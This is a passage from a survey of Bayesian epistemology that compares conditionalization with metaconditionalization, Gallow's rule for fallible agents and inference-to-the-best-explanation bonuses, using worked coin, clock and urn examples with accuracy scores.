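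Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, goes further and abandons the appeal to plans. We judge a plan by the results we expect from carrying it out, she argues, so a planner may use everything she can predict about that situation, including facts she won't know when she is in it. Conditionalizing uses only what the person has learned. Horowitz therefore defends the disposition to conditionalize instead. She imagines Connie and Donnie, who both think that her new pet is almost certainly green if it is a lizard. On learning that it is a lizard, Connie is disposed to become confident that it is green, and Donnie that it is blue. Donnie's disposition leads him to a belief that is inaccurate by his own lights, given what he has learned, and this is a fault even if he never made a plan. Horowitz leaves the details of the defence open, and it still relies on earlier conditional opinions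 as the standard for later ones.

People can also fail to carry out their plans, and may know this in advance. Horowitz discusses a case from the literature in which a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Paris, then sees from the altimeter that she is high enough for lack of oxygen to impair her reasoning. Schoenfield argues that the best plan to make may differ from the best plan to follow. A pilot who tries to conditionalize may get the calculation wrong, but she can easily suspend judgment. Topey replies that the two plans are the same if we compare only the rules that she can count on following, since any other rule was never one of her options. Greaves and Wallace have in mind someone who has no cognitive limits and knows it. In Topey's view, any fault in the argument lies in how far it idealizes the person.

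### When whole plans and single updates disagree

Someone who minimizes expected loss can evaluate a whole plan or one update at a time and reach the same result, because the total is the sum of a part for heads and a part for tails. In *Accurate Updating for the Risk-Sensitive*, Campbell-Moore and Salow (2020) show that the two methods can give different results for people who care about risk. They use a theory by Lara Buchak. In terms of losses, a person starts from the worst loss that an option could bring and subtracts each possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and the function r represents her attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected loss. If r(p) = p², unlikely improvements count for less, and she is cautious.

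A cautious person needs a different score, because under the Brier score she would generally rate some credence closer to one half above her own. For r(p) = p², Campbell-Moore and Salow divide the Brier score by the credence or by one minus the credence, whichever is larger. With this score she again rates her own credence best. If the woman with the coin is cautious in this way, her risk-weighted losses are as follows:

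| Plan for the credence in A | Whole plan, before the toss | Update after heads | Update after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 after heads, 1/4 after tails | 0.430 | 0.444 | 0.375 |
| 0.7 after heads, 0.3 after tails | 0.420 | 0.446 | 0.379 |

Before the toss, she prefers the second plan, under which she does not conditionalize. Its worst possible loss is 0.70, whereas conditionalizing would give her a loss of 0.75 if the coin is A and lands tails. But once the coin has landed, whether heads or tails, she will prefer the credence she would get by conditionalizing.

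Campbell-Moore and Salow use the Allais paradox to argue that a person whose preference changes once she sees the evidence should follow the later preference, even if it departs from her plan. Suppose she holds one of a hundred lottery tickets and must choose between a safe option and a risky one. On tickets 1 to 11, the safe option pays $1 million, while the risky option pays nothing on ticket 1 and $5 million on the other ten. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under either option, $1 million in one version of the lottery and nothing in the other. Many people would choose the safe option in the first version and the risky one in the second. But once a person with these preferences learns that her ticket is among the first eleven, the two versions offer the same choice, so in one of them she will abandon the option she had planned to take. Anyone who thinks these preferences are reasonable must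 accept that a rational person sometimes drops the plan she rated best.

Campbell-Moore and Salow conclude that if considerations of accuracy support any update rule for risk-sensitive people, they support conditionalization. Advocates of "resolute choice", who think people should stick to their plans, would dispute the step from the lottery. The argument for the single update also has a weakness. For some functions r, though not for p², Campbell-Moore and Salow must rescale the leftover credences or the function r to get sensible results, and they are not sure whether this already assumes conditionalization.

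Their work also gives people who reject expected utility less reason to accept the dominance argument. The argument requires a strictly proper score, but a risk-sensitive person using such a score would rate other credences above her own, so she has no reason to accept that score.

### The reflection principle

Bas van Fraassen proposed a direct link between present and future credences in 1984. His reflection principle, in the form that Horowitz gives, requires that a person's credence in a proposition be n, on the supposition that her future credence in it will be n. It follows that her present credence must equal the average of the credences she expects to have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If the woman plans to conditionalize, she meets this requirement:

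0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.5.

If she plans to change her confidence in A to 0.9 or 0.1, her expected confidence after the toss is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. So she expects the toss to raise her confidence in A, though she has no more reason to be confident in A now than before she made the plan.

Plans other than conditionalizing can have the same average. For example, a plan to move to 0.7 after heads and 0.2 after tails also averages 0.5. The conditional form of the principle rules this plan out, because her later credence will be 0.7 only if the coin lands heads, and her credence in A given heads is 2/3, not 0.7.

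Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book argument, as Rescorla (2016) recounts in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*. Many philosophers reject it as a general requirement. If the woman knows that someone will slip her a drug that makes her certain the coin is A, she should not become certain now. Maher calls the Dutch book argument for the principle fallacious in *Diachronic Rationality*. *Diachronic Dutch Book Arguments* raises the worry that, if such an argument can mislead us about this principle, Lewis's argument for conditionalization may mislead us too. Briggs amends the principle so that a person defers to her future credence only after correcting it for any expected departure from conditionalizing. If the woman knows that she will overreact to heads, she should subtract 0.233 from the 0.9 she foresees, which gives 2/3.

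### Which changes of credence could be learning?

The principle is more plausible when a person gains information than when she takes a drug, but it can be hard to tell which has happened. Someone who glimpses a chair in a dim room may become more confident that it is green without being able to state any proposition she has learned. In *Superconditioning*, Huttegger (2024) asks when we could represent such a change as conditionalizing on something, even something the person has no concept of. Superconditioning means representing the change this way by adding finer possibilities to the ones she has opinions about.

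Suppose a person with prior P will move to one of the posteriors P₁, …, Pₙ. Huttegger proves that we can represent this shift as conditionalizing on a member of some partition exactly when there are weights B₁, …, Bₙ, none negative and adding up to 1, such that

P(s) = B₁P₁(s) + … + BₙPₙ(s) for every possibility s.

This is a general form of the reflection principle. It requires only that the weights exist, so the person need not have opinions about her future credences.

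One direction of the proof is easy. If the posteriors come from conditionalizing on a partition, the prior is their average, weighted by the probability of each piece of evidence. For the other direction, we build the missing evidence. Take someone who has opinions only about which coin it is, and who will move from 0.5 in A to either 0.9 or 0.1. Weights of one half each give the right average. We add an imaginary signal with two values and multiply each posterior by its weight:

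| | First signal | Second signal |
|---|---|---|
| Coin A | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Coin B | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Her credence in A is still 0.5, and conditionalizing on the first signal gives 0.45/0.5, or 0.9.

No imaginary signal can make the woman's overreacting plan pass, because she also has opinions about the toss. She will end up certain of heads or certain of tails, so her average future credence in heads matches her present one only if the weights are 0.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails. With those weights, her average credence in "A and heads" is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, but her present credence in it is 0.4. Of the plans that leave her certain how the coin landed, only conditionalizing passes.

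The test is much weaker when applied to a single posterior. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell had shown that, with finitely many possibilities, one can represent a shift to a given posterior as conditionalizing unless the posterior gives positive credence to a possibility that previously had zero. One observed change of mind therefore reveals little unless we also know which other posteriors the person might have reached. Huttegger takes failure of the general principle to indicate, at least to a first approximation, that the shift did not come from learning. Passing shows only that some evidence could have produced the shift, since a drug that sent a person to 0.9 or 0.1 at random, with equal chances, would also pass.

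### Four properties

We can now distinguish four properties that an agent (a person or a machine) might have. Each sets a stricter requirement than the last on how the agent's opinions fit together.

- Calibrated outputs: the probabilities it states match the frequencies of events.
- Coherence at a time: the credences it has at any one moment obey the probability axioms.
- Conditionalizing over time: it is coherent, and it conditionalizes on whatever it learns.
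- Reflectively endorsed updating: it follows an update plan that its own credences rate as the most accurate available, and it keeps to that plan.

Calibration is somewhat different because it depends on the world as well as on the agent. Someone who starts every trial with a credence of 0.9 in A can be coherent and conditionalize correctly but still be miscalibrated. He will give heads a probability of 0.76 before each first toss, but if the coins are an even mixture, only 60 percent of those tosses will land heads. A forecaster who always says 60 percent would be calibrated without updating at all.

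Whether an agent has conditionalized depends on the updates she actually makes. A woman who moves to 2/3 after heads has conditionalized, even if she would have jumped to 0.1 after tails. To endorse her plan, however, she must evaluate all of it, including what she would have done after tails. She must also use the credences she has before the evidence arrives, since she would approve of any coherent result if she used her later ones.

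Suppose an agent has coherent credences, its evidence will come from a partition, and it has a settled plan to conditionalize, which it will carry out whatever it learns. By Greaves and Wallace's theorem, if accuracy is measured by a strictly proper score, this plan has higher expected accuracy by the agent's own credences than any available plan that differs from it on evidence the agent thinks possible. Because the plan is settled, the agent also keeps to it, and its updating is reflectively endorsed. The agent doesn't need to know the theorem or have any opinion about its own reasoning. The theorem does not establish whether a trained AI model has such a plan.

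## What if an agent can be wrong about its evidence?

So far, the woman with the coin has been certain that she will learn "heads" if and only if the coin lands heads. But real observers overlook things and misread what they see. Schoenfield argues that the expected-loss theorem supports a different rule from conditionalization for such observers.

Suppose the woman can't see the toss, but a friend can, and he knows which coin it is. He will tell her "heads" if coin A lands heads, and otherwise say nothing. So she will learn either that the coin landed heads or nothing about it. These possibilities are not an evidence partition, because "heads" is also true when coin B lands heads and the friend says nothing. If she conditionalizes, her credence in A rises to 2/3 when she learns "heads" and stays at 0.5 when she learns nothing. Her expected Brier score is 0.194.

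She can do much better by considering when she would learn each thing. She learns "heads" only if the coin is A, so she should then be certain of A. Her credence that her friend will say nothing is 0.6, but her credence that the coin is A and her friend will say nothing is only 0.1. If her friend says nothing, she should therefore lower her credence in A to 1/6. This plan has an expected score of 0.083. It follows metaconditionalization, the rule that on learning E one should conditionalize on the proposition that E is what one learned. *Accurate Updating* (Schultheis 2025) traces the rule to 1998 work by Matthias Hild. Schoenfield calls it conditionalization*.

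One might object that the woman has learned more than "heads", since she also heard her friend speak. "My friend said heads" and "my friend said nothing" form a partition, and conditionalizing on them gives the same credences as metaconditionalizing. Much of the debate is about whether we can always redescribe evidence this way.

### Schoenfield's proof

Let T(X) be the proposition that X is a person's total evidence, that is, everything she learns from an experience. The theorem assumes that the propositions she might learn form a partition (Schoenfield calls this partitionality) and that she is certain that whatever she learns is true (factivity). Schoenfield proves that both assumptions hold exactly when she is certain, for each X she might learn, that T(X) is true if and only if X is.

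Suppose first that the propositions she might learn form a partition and that her evidence is factive, meaning that whatever she learns is true. Then X is true if she learns it. Conversely, if X is true, she learns X, because she will learn a true proposition and X is the only true one in the partition. Now suppose instead that she is certain that each X is true exactly when T(X) is, where T(X) is the proposition that X is her total evidence. Exactly one proposition will be her total evidence, so exactly one T(X) is true. The X's must therefore form a partition too, and she is certain that whatever she learns is true.

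The proof of the expected-loss theorem requires only a partition, and the T(X) form one even when the X's do not. A person who follows a plan has the credences it assigns to X in exactly the worlds where T(X) is true, so we can group the possibilities by T(X) instead of by X. The rest of the proof is unchanged. The best credences for each group are her prior credences conditional on T(X), so the best plan is to metaconditionalize. When partitionality and factivity hold, X and T(X) are equivalent for her, so conditionalizing and metaconditionalizing give the same credences.

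The rules also give different credences when evidence can be false. Suppose the woman watches the toss herself but misreads the coin one time in ten, whichever way it lands, and suppose her evidence is what she reads. If she reads "heads" and conditionalizes on it, she becomes certain of heads, and her credence in A becomes 2/3. If she metaconditionalizes, she becomes certain only that she read "heads". Her credence that the coin landed heads is then 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93, and her credence in A is 0.64. Her expected Brier score for "heads" is 0.089 if she metaconditionalizes and 0.1 if she conditionalizes.

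The proof does not depend on a particular account of learning. Richard Jeffrey held that some experiences shift a person's credences without making her certain of anything. Schoenfield's argument implies that, in these cases too, the plan with the highest expected accuracy is to conditionalize on the proposition that those shifts occurred.

### Must one be certain of what one has learned?

Conditionalizing on a proposition means giving it credence 1, so if rational plans are those that maximize expected accuracy, anyone who learns P must become certain that she learned P. Schoenfield notes that this requirement is weaker than the principle that anyone who knows something is in a position to know that she knows it, which one can apply repeatedly. But many philosophers who reject that principle will dislike this requirement too.

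She also proves a more general result. A theory of rationality must hold that some feature of a person's situation, such as her evidence or her experience, determines which credences she should have. If the theory also says that rational plans maximize expected accuracy, then a rational person is certain that she has a particular version of that feature if and only if she has it. On such a theory, rational people are never wrong or unsure about that feature.

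Schoenfield thinks that defenders of the original theorem would need strong assumptions to claim that rational people always meet its two conditions. Someone about to switch on a radio might learn that it is raining in Singapore, but it might also be raining there without her learning it. The same problem arises if we say that she really learns only that the radio reported rain, because she might hear static while the report goes out. It arises even if we say that she learns only about her experience of hearing a report, because that experience might include a British accent that she could notice but doesn't. The defenders' claim also requires her to be certain in advance that she will learn only facts about her experience. Small children seem to learn about the world before they have the concept of an experience, and it is unclear why adults should rule out learning in the same way.

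Evidence externalism is the view that people can fail to know what their own evidence is. More precisely, a person's total evidence can be E even though E does not entail that it is her total evidence. Internalists say that this never happens. *Updating for Externalists* (Gallow 2018) describes an example that Timothy Williamson has used against internalism, in which a person looks at a wall. If the wall is red and the light is white, her evidence includes the fact that the wall is red. If the wall is white and the light is red, her evidence is only that the wall looks red, but she can't tell that this is all she has.

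The wall example also makes metaconditionalization look odd. Suppose she always gets the stronger evidence when the wall is red. Then "it looks red" is her total evidence only when the lighting misleads her. Metaconditionalization then requires her to become certain that the wall is not red. No plan could be more accurate, but an externalist will say that nobody misled by the lighting could carry it out.

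An internalist can answer that the agent's evidence is the same in both cases: the wall looks red. This restores the partition, but Gallow remarks that it may lead to scepticism, because the agent never gets evidence about the wall itself. Internalists can also add introspective evidence. Suppose a person secretly looks under one of three cups and might learn either that the ball is not under cup 1 or that it is not under cup 2. These propositions overlap, because both could be true. If she also always learns how her credences have just changed, the overlap disappears, because she cannot have made both changes. This assumes that introspection never fails.

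### The unmarked clock

In Williamson's other example, someone glimpses a clock without numerals from a distance and sees roughly where the hand points. What she learns depends on the hand's actual position, since her eyes respond to that position, though imprecisely.

We can calculate the losses in a version with twelve positions, which is this report's illustration and not a published result. The hand is equally likely to be at any position, and the person's evidence is that it is at the true position or one of the two beside it. If the hand is at 1, she learns only that it is at 12, 1 or 2. She knows that glimpses work this way, so if she could also tell that this was her total evidence, she could infer that the hand was exactly at 1. But she can't see that precisely. An externalist concludes that she can't tell from her evidence what her evidence is. Others, including Bernhard Salow and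 Robert Stalnaker, keep part of the internalist view and reject a premise about what a glimpse can reveal.

If she conditionalizes, she has a credence of 1/3 in each of the three positions. Her Brier score, summed over the positions, is (2/3)² + 2 × (1/3)² = 2/3. If she metaconditionalizes without error, she becomes certain of the middle position, which is always the true one, and her score is 0.

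Now suppose she identifies her evidence correctly with probability q, and is otherwise wrong by one position. With the hand at 1, she might take her evidence to be "1, 2 or 3". If she was trying to conditionalize, this does no harm, because she still has a credence of 1/3 in the true position and her score is still 2/3. If she was trying to metaconditionalize, she becomes certain of 2. She loses 1 for having no credence in the truth and another 1 for being certain of a falsehood, which makes 2 in all. Her expected score from metaconditionalizing is therefore

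q × 0 + (1 − q) × 2 = 2(1 − q),

and this is below 2/3 only if q is above 2/3.

Log loss changes the comparison. Conditionalizing gives a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10, however often the agent errs. Metaconditionalizing gives zero loss when she is right and infinite loss when she is wrong, so its expected loss is infinite unless her probability of error is zero.

### Plans that misfire

Aaron Bronfman had already suggested that accuracy arguments should compare only the plans a person can competently execute. If she cannot always tell what she has learned, metaconditionalization may not be one of them. Schoenfield replies that the relevant abilities are hard to specify. A parent may reasonably but wrongly believe that she could never doubt that her child is the best player on the team. If the plans that count are those she believes she can execute, all of them leave her certain that the child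 is the best, so she is required to be certain of it even after watching the child play badly.

Schoenfield also points out that Greaves and Wallace's ideal reasoner may lack information but processes what she has perfectly. Conditionalization already requires her to be certain of everything her evidence entails. Metaconditionalization only adds the step of forming the proposition "I learned P" from the proposition P she learned, and conditionalizing on that instead. An ideal reasoner should be able to do this. An externalist can answer that she has to start from the right P, and that this is the step humans can get wrong.

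Gallow has the agent allow for this kind of error when she chooses a plan. He imagines a person in a room with a television screen and four buttons in a circle. The screen shows a number from 1 to 4, and she tries to press the matching button. Each button sets her credences to particular values, which are shown outside the room on a display she cannot see. Her hands shake, so she sometimes presses a neighbouring button without noticing. The screen stands for her experience, and the buttons stand for the updates she has planned. She can decide in advance what each button will do, but she cannot control whether she presses the right one.

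If button 2 made her certain that the screen had shown 2, she would be certain of a falsehood whenever she pressed it by mistake. Gallow calculates what credences the button should give her instead. In his example, the hand of an unmarked clock can be at any of four positions. She starts with equal credence in each and has an 80 percent chance of responding correctly, with the errors divided evenly between the two neighbouring positions. Button 2 should then give her a credence of 0.8 that the hand is at 2 and 0.1 for each neighbouring position. She should also remain unsure which button she pressed, with a credence of 0.66 in button 2, 0.16 in each of its neighbours and 0.02 in button 4.

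Let U(E) be the proposition that she makes the update she had planned for E, and write c for her prior credences. In Gallow's general rule, her new credence in H after that update is

Σ c(H | T(F)) × c(T(F) | U(E)),

where the sum runs over every F that might have been her evidence. She takes the credence that metaconditionalizing on each F would give her, and weights it by how likely F is to have been her evidence, given that she has made the update for E. Gallow proves that this rule has the highest expected accuracy among the plans available to her. The proof covers every strictly proper measure that adds up across propositions and depends, for each one, only on the credence and on whether the proposition is true.

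In the clock with twelve positions, the rule gives q to the position she identifies and (1 − q)/2 to each neighbour. The expected Brier scores are:

| Chance of identifying the evidence (q) | Conditionalization | Metaconditionalization | Gallow's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.667 | 1.333 | 0.667 |
| 1/2 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.625 |
| 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.400 | 0.340 |
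| 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.185 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |

Gallow's rule matches metaconditionalization when the agent never errs. It matches conditionalization when q is 1/3 and she does no better than if she picked the middle position at random from the three. Its expected log loss is also finite. At q = 0.8, it is 0.64, compared with 1.10 for conditionalization.

A person who follows metaconditionalization always becomes certain of exactly one T(X), and these propositions form a partition even if the evidence she may receive does not. Gallow observes that if "evidence" means whatever one may rationally be certain of, metaconditionalization is the internalist's conditionalization. In his view, a rule is fully externalist only if it leaves her unsure of T(X).

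He gives another reason, taken from Salow, why externalists should not conditionalize. A ball is under one of three cups, and a person has a credence of 1/3 in each. She will learn either that it is not under cup 1 or that it is not under cup 3. An externalist might allow that she can learn one of these without learning which one she learned. If she conditionalizes, her credence in cup 2 rises to 1/2 either way. She can use this to deceive herself about whether she is popular. Suppose her credence that she is popular is 1/3. She asks someone who knows to put the ball under cup 2 if she is, and otherwise to toss a coin between cups 1 and 3. The helper then shows her that cup 1 is empty or that cup 3 is, but never shows her what is under cup 2. Her credence that she is popular rises to 1/2 whether or not she is. Repeating the experiment raises it to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9.

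This violates the reflection principle, since her expected credence after the experiment is higher than her credence before it. Salow concludes that externalism is false, while Gallow concludes that externalists should give up conditionalization. Gallow's rule always satisfies the principle. An externalist who wants to conditionalize could deny that experiments like this are possible. Not all overlapping evidence leads to the problem. In the clock with twelve positions, a person who conditionalizes has an expected later credence of 1/12 in each position, the same as before.

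### Adopting a rule and following it

Schultheis makes a related criticism of the argument from Schoenfield's theorem. A person adopts an update rule when she plans or intends to follow it, but she follows it only if she ends up with the credences it recommends. In the unmarked clock example, someone who adopts conditionalization may fail to follow it because she conditionalizes on the wrong interval. Schoenfield's theorem compares rules on the assumption that people follow them, so it would show which rule to adopt only if a person were sure to follow whichever one she adopted. Externalists deny that she is.

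Schultheis argues that this does not rescue conditionalization for externalists. She considers a rule she calls accurate metaconditionalization. Under this rule, a person who takes her evidence to be E conditionalizes on the claim that her evidence is E and that she has identified it correctly. In the clock example, this makes her certain of the middle position, just as metaconditionalization does. In other cases the second part of the claim can matter. For instance, if she reads clocks better in good light, conditionalizing on having identified her evidence correctly will also raise her credence that the light is good.

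Her continuity argument starts from x, a person's credence that she will identify her evidence correctly. We hold fixed what the person believes on the supposition that she will succeed and what she believes on the supposition that she will fail, so the expected loss of adopting each rule depends only on x. At x = 1 she is certain that she will follow whichever rule she adopts, so Schoenfield's theorem applies, and metaconditionalizing is strictly better if the two rules disagree somewhere. Both expected losses vary continuously near x = 1, so accurate metaconditionalization is still better for all x close enough to 1.

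In the twelve-position clock, the two losses are 2(1 − x) and a constant 2/3, which are equal at x = 2/3. Schultheis notes that in some models of the clock, any x above 50 percent is enough. We get that result if the person's errors are always by two or more positions. A mistaken attempt to conditionalize then excludes the true position and has a loss of 4/3, so the expected loss of conditionalizing is (2/3)x + (4/3)(1 − x). This is greater than 2(1 − x) whenever x is above 1/2.

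Justifying conditionalization by its accuracy would therefore require a natural class of fallible people for whom it is the best rule to adopt. Schultheis doubts that one exists, because it would have to exclude everyone who is confident enough that they will identify their evidence correctly, and she sees no principled reason to exclude them. Externalists might reply that nobody can metaconditionalize reliably, but the argument assumes only that people can try to.

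The theorem gives no general figure for how confident one must be, and it does not support metaconditionalizing for people who are less confident. It also assumes that losses are bounded. Log loss is unbounded, and under it no value of x below 1 is enough.

Schultheis also doubts that Gallow has found the best rule for fallible people. She discusses a similar rule, on which a person who guesses that her evidence is E conditionalizes on the fact that she guessed E. This is the best rule to adopt if she is never wrong about what she guessed. But the reasons for thinking that people can be wrong about their evidence seem to apply to their guesses as well. The button parable suggests a partial reply. The person in the room does not need to know which button she pressed, because its effect is already set. The chance of pressing the wrong button can represent every error between the screen and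 her new credences. The reply fails if her errors can also leave her with credences that none of the buttons would produce.

### Can an externalist keep conditionalization?

Some externalists apply conditionalization to an ur-prior, a set of credences that represents a person's opinions before she had any evidence. Ur-prior conditionalization requires that her credences at any time equal her ur-prior conditional on all the evidence she has at that time. It differs from ordinary conditionalization when she loses evidence, because someone who follows the ordinary rule never gives up a certainty. In *Accuracy and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, Das (2018) argues that any accuracy-based argument for the ur-prior rule will conflict with evidence externalism, which he defines as the view that evidence may entail substantive propositions about the external world.

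Schoenfield's equivalence helps to explain why moving to the ur-prior doesn't remove the difficulty. To derive ur-prior conditionalization from the expected-loss theorem, we have to calculate expected loss with the ur-prior, which must therefore assign probability 1 to each X being the agent's evidence exactly when X is true. A person about to look at a clock might have learned from experience that her eyes are reliable, but an ur-prior reflects no experience, so this certainty would have to be rational before she had any evidence at all.

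Zendejas Medina offers another strategy, arguing that externalism conflicts with the accuracy argument only on a mistaken view of how plans bind the people who make them. On the narrower requirement he considers, a person who learns E must do what was best for the case where E is true. In the clock example, the person has learned "12, 1 or 2", and the credences with the lowest expected loss for that case are 1/3 in each position. The plan "if my evidence is '12, 1 or 2', be certain of 1" does not bind her, because she has not learned that this is her evidence. She can therefore conditionalize even though, before the glimpse, she expected flawless metaconditionalizing to be more accurate. An externalist who adopts this strategy must accept that the plan with the lowest expected loss is not always the one to carry out, even when its condition is true.

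In *Bayes Is Back* (2025), Meehan and Zhang still link rationality to accuracy, but they propose to judge an update rule by its total expected accuracy across all learning situations, rather than by its expected accuracy in each one. A learning situation specifies what a person would learn in each possible world, so the glimpse of the clock is one and the friend's report is another. Meehan and Zhang concede that conditionalization does not have the highest expected accuracy in every learning situation, but they prove that it has the highest total of any rule that meets a condition they call global evidential constancy.

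On a natural reading of that term, a rule meets the condition if, given the same prior, it responds to the same evidence in the same way in every learning situation. Greaves and Wallace's availability condition is weaker, because it requires this only within a single situation. Metaconditionalization meets their condition but not the stronger one, since its response to "12, 1 or 2" depends on in which cases the person would have learned that.

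Two more clocks show the difference. In the original clock, the evidence is the true position and the ones on either side. In the second, it is the true position and the next two clockwise, and in the third, the true position and the two before it. If someone learns "12, 1 or 2", the hand points to 1 in the original clock, 12 in the second and 2 in the third. A globally constant rule must assign the same probabilities in all three cases. If the clocks count equally, the best assignment is 1/3 to each position, which is what conditionalization gives. Its total Brier score is 3 × 2/3 = 2. Assigning probability 1 to the middle position would score 0 + 2 + 2 = 4.

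The same reasoning applies to any finite set of worlds if we count once every learning situation in which evidence is always true. For any proposition X, the number of these situations in which an agent would learn X is the same at every world in X. So when we add up the expected losses from responding to X in the same way every time, the worlds in X keep the relative weights they have in the agent's prior. By strict propriety, the best such response is the prior conditional on X. The count must exclude false evidence, because if we also included every situation in which agents learn falsehoods, the worlds outside X would count just as much as those in X, and the best constant response would be to ignore the evidence.

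Metaconditionalization has a total score of 0 over the three clocks, so conditionalization wins only because the constancy condition excludes metaconditionalization. The condition has some appeal, since it reflects the idea that what a body of evidence supports, for someone with a given prior, should not depend on what else she might have learned. But the woman whose friend says "heads" only for coin A seems to need to know what else she might have learned. If she knows his policy, it is hard to see why she should care how her rule would perform with other friends. Conditionalization's win also depends on weighting the three clocks equally. If 80 percent of glimpses were of the original clock and 10 percent were of each of the other two, the best constant response would assign 0.8 to the middle position and 0.1 to each of the others.

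An externalist can also keep conditionalization by giving up the attempt to derive it from accuracy. In *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, Beddor (2026) reads Williamson as holding that conditionalization is the right response to external evidence and that no more basic norm explains why. Beddor hopes to derive it from reliability, a tendency to be accurate across relevantly similar situations. He objects that most of this debate is externalist only about the evidence that goes into an update. The expected accuracy of each rule is still calculated from the agent's own credences, which might be highly unreliable.

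In the clock example, suppose a man believes that he identifies his evidence 90 percent of the time, but he actually does so only half the time. He expects a Brier score of 0.2 from metaconditionalizing and 0.185 from Gallow's rule, both much better than the 0.667 he would get by conditionalizing. But his actual average score will be worse than 0.667 with either rule: 1 with metaconditionalizing and 0.865 with Gallow's rule, which uses his mistaken estimate.

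## Do other update rules or other measures of accuracy do better?

The philosopher Igor Douven has used computer simulations to measure how accurate different update rules turn out to be, rather than comparing their expected losses. He reports several tests in which conditionalization comes second to a rule that gives extra credence to good explanations.

### A bonus for the best explanation

Inference to the best explanation means favouring the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. Someone who conditionalizes can already do this to some extent, because she can start with a higher credence in hypotheses that explain more, and because a good explanation often makes the evidence more probable. Douven's rule adds a further bonus. Van Fraassen sketched the rule in 1989 while arguing against it, and Douven later made it precise. Pettigrew (2020), in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues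 of inference to the best explanation*, sets it out. After learning E, a person's new credence in a hypothesis H is

(P(E | H) × P(H) + b) / total.

Here P stands for her prior credences, and b is a fixed bonus if H best explains all her evidence so far and 0 if it doesn't. Hypotheses that tie for best share the bonus. The total is the sum of the top line over all the hypotheses. If the bonus is always zero, the rule is conditionalization. In Douven's simulations, the best explanation is the hypothesis that makes the evidence most probable.

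Suppose the woman with the coin uses a bonus of 0.1. Heads is more probable with coin A, so after heads the bonus goes to A, and her credence in A is (0.4 + 0.1)/0.7, or about 0.71, instead of the 2/3 that conditionalization gives. After tails the bonus goes to B, and her credence in A is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, instead of 1/4. In both cases her credence moves a little further than it would under conditionalization.

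Douven's first test measures how quickly credence in the true hypothesis becomes high. An urn holds ten balls, each violet or green, and there are eleven hypotheses about how many are violet. The simulation starts with equal credence in each hypothesis. It draws a ball, replaces it and updates 500 times, and repeats this sequence 1,000 times for every composition of the urn. Douven finds the draw at which the credence in the true hypothesis is most likely to pass 0.9 for the first time. For every composition, that draw comes earlier with the bonus than without it. This also holds if the credence must stay above 0.9 for the remaining draws.

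Pettigrew answers with a terrible rule that wins this contest. It leaves a person's credences alone for ten draws, then makes her permanently certain that the urn matches her sample. If she ever finds the truth, she finds it on the tenth draw. But if the urn holds five balls of each colour, ten draws will match it only about a quarter of the time, and otherwise she will be certain of a falsehood.

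Douven sees a practical advantage in speed, since a medical researcher would like to announce a new treatment before her Bayesian competitors do. But announcing early helps only if the treatment works, and she has to weigh that risk at every stage of the research. Brown's theorem on the practical value of update plans covers this case. Pettigrew extends it to a series of decisions, assuming that facing a particular decision gives a person no information about the world beyond her evidence. If she conditionalizes, her choices at every stage then have the highest expected value, calculated with her prior. Douven also describes a game in which players raise a hand whenever their credence in some hypothesis passes 0.9. This game tends to favour the player with the bonus. Pettigrew objects that no Bayesian would choose to play that way. If a correct call earned a point and a wrong one lost a point,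 for instance, a Bayesian would raise her hand at any credence above 0.5.

Douven also tested accuracy by running sequences of 1,000 draws and comparing Brier scores at five stages. For every composition of the urn and at every stage, the rule with the bonus was more likely to produce the more accurate credences. The coin case shows how this can happen. The woman's credence that the bonus will make her more accurate is 0.7, as it was with the overreacting plan. But the bonus lowers her Brier score by at most 0.03 when it helps and raises it by 0.07 or 0.08 when it doesn't, so her expected score is worse with the bonus (0.211) than without it (0.208).

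Douven accepts that his rule is usually slightly more accurate and occasionally much less accurate, but thinks it reasonable to care about being more accurate most of the time. Pettigrew compares this to taking a drug with a two-in-three chance of a slight improvement and a one-in-three chance of disaster, which nobody should take even though it usually helps. Someone who rejects expected utility for other reasons still has to answer the dominance argument. Both theorems hold however she weights the different times in her life, so it doesn't matter whether she wants accuracy soon or in the long run.

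The simulations also fix the contents of the urn, which the person does not know. For a particular urn, many rules can beat conditionalization, including one that makes her certain of the urn's actual contents at once. If we instead pick one of the eleven urns at random, her equal starting credences match the actual chances, and conditionalizing must have the lowest average Brier score at every stage.

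Douven also replies to Lewis's Dutch book by changing the prior to fit the rule. In the coin case, conditionalizing on the new prior would have to give A a probability of 0.71 after heads and 0.2 after tails. Pettigrew points out that such priors conflict with known chances. The woman should give heads a probability of 0.8 conditional on the coin being A, but the new prior then makes her give heads 0.29 conditional on the coin being B, where the chance is 0.4. He adds that someone who departs from the chances in this way will accept bets that have an expected loss when calculated from the chances.

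Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers claim a stronger result for groups whose members update on their own draws, then average their credences with those of neighbours who hold similar opinions. They argue that the bonus makes these members more accurate on every reasonable understanding of accuracy. But averaging is not the same as conditionalizing on the neighbours' opinions, so Greaves and Wallace's theorem doesn't settle which rule works best when combined with averaging.

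### When learning a truth lowers accuracy

Conditionalizing on a truth can also make a person less accurate. Suppose Tom committed a murder, and a detective has a credence of 0.1 that he did it, 0.5 that Harry did and 0.4 that Dick did. She learns that Harry is innocent and conditionalizes, which gives her 0.2 in Tom, 0 in Harry and 0.8 in Dick. Her Brier score rises from 0.9² + 0.5² + 0.4² = 1.22 to 0.8² + 0² + 0.8² = 1.28. The suspects come from *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism* (Lewis and Fallis 2016), which uses such cases against the accuracy arguments. The numbers come from Schwarz's *Decreasing accuracy through learning*.

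Her credence in the truth has doubled, which takes 0.17 off her score. But the rest of her credence was split between two falsehoods and is now all on one, which adds 0.23 because squaring penalizes one large error more than two moderate ones. Log loss depends only on her credence in the true possibility, so it improves from 2.30 to 1.61.

To compare this with the theorem, suppose she was about to learn whether Harry did it. The table gives her scores for each possible murderer, with her prior credence in brackets.

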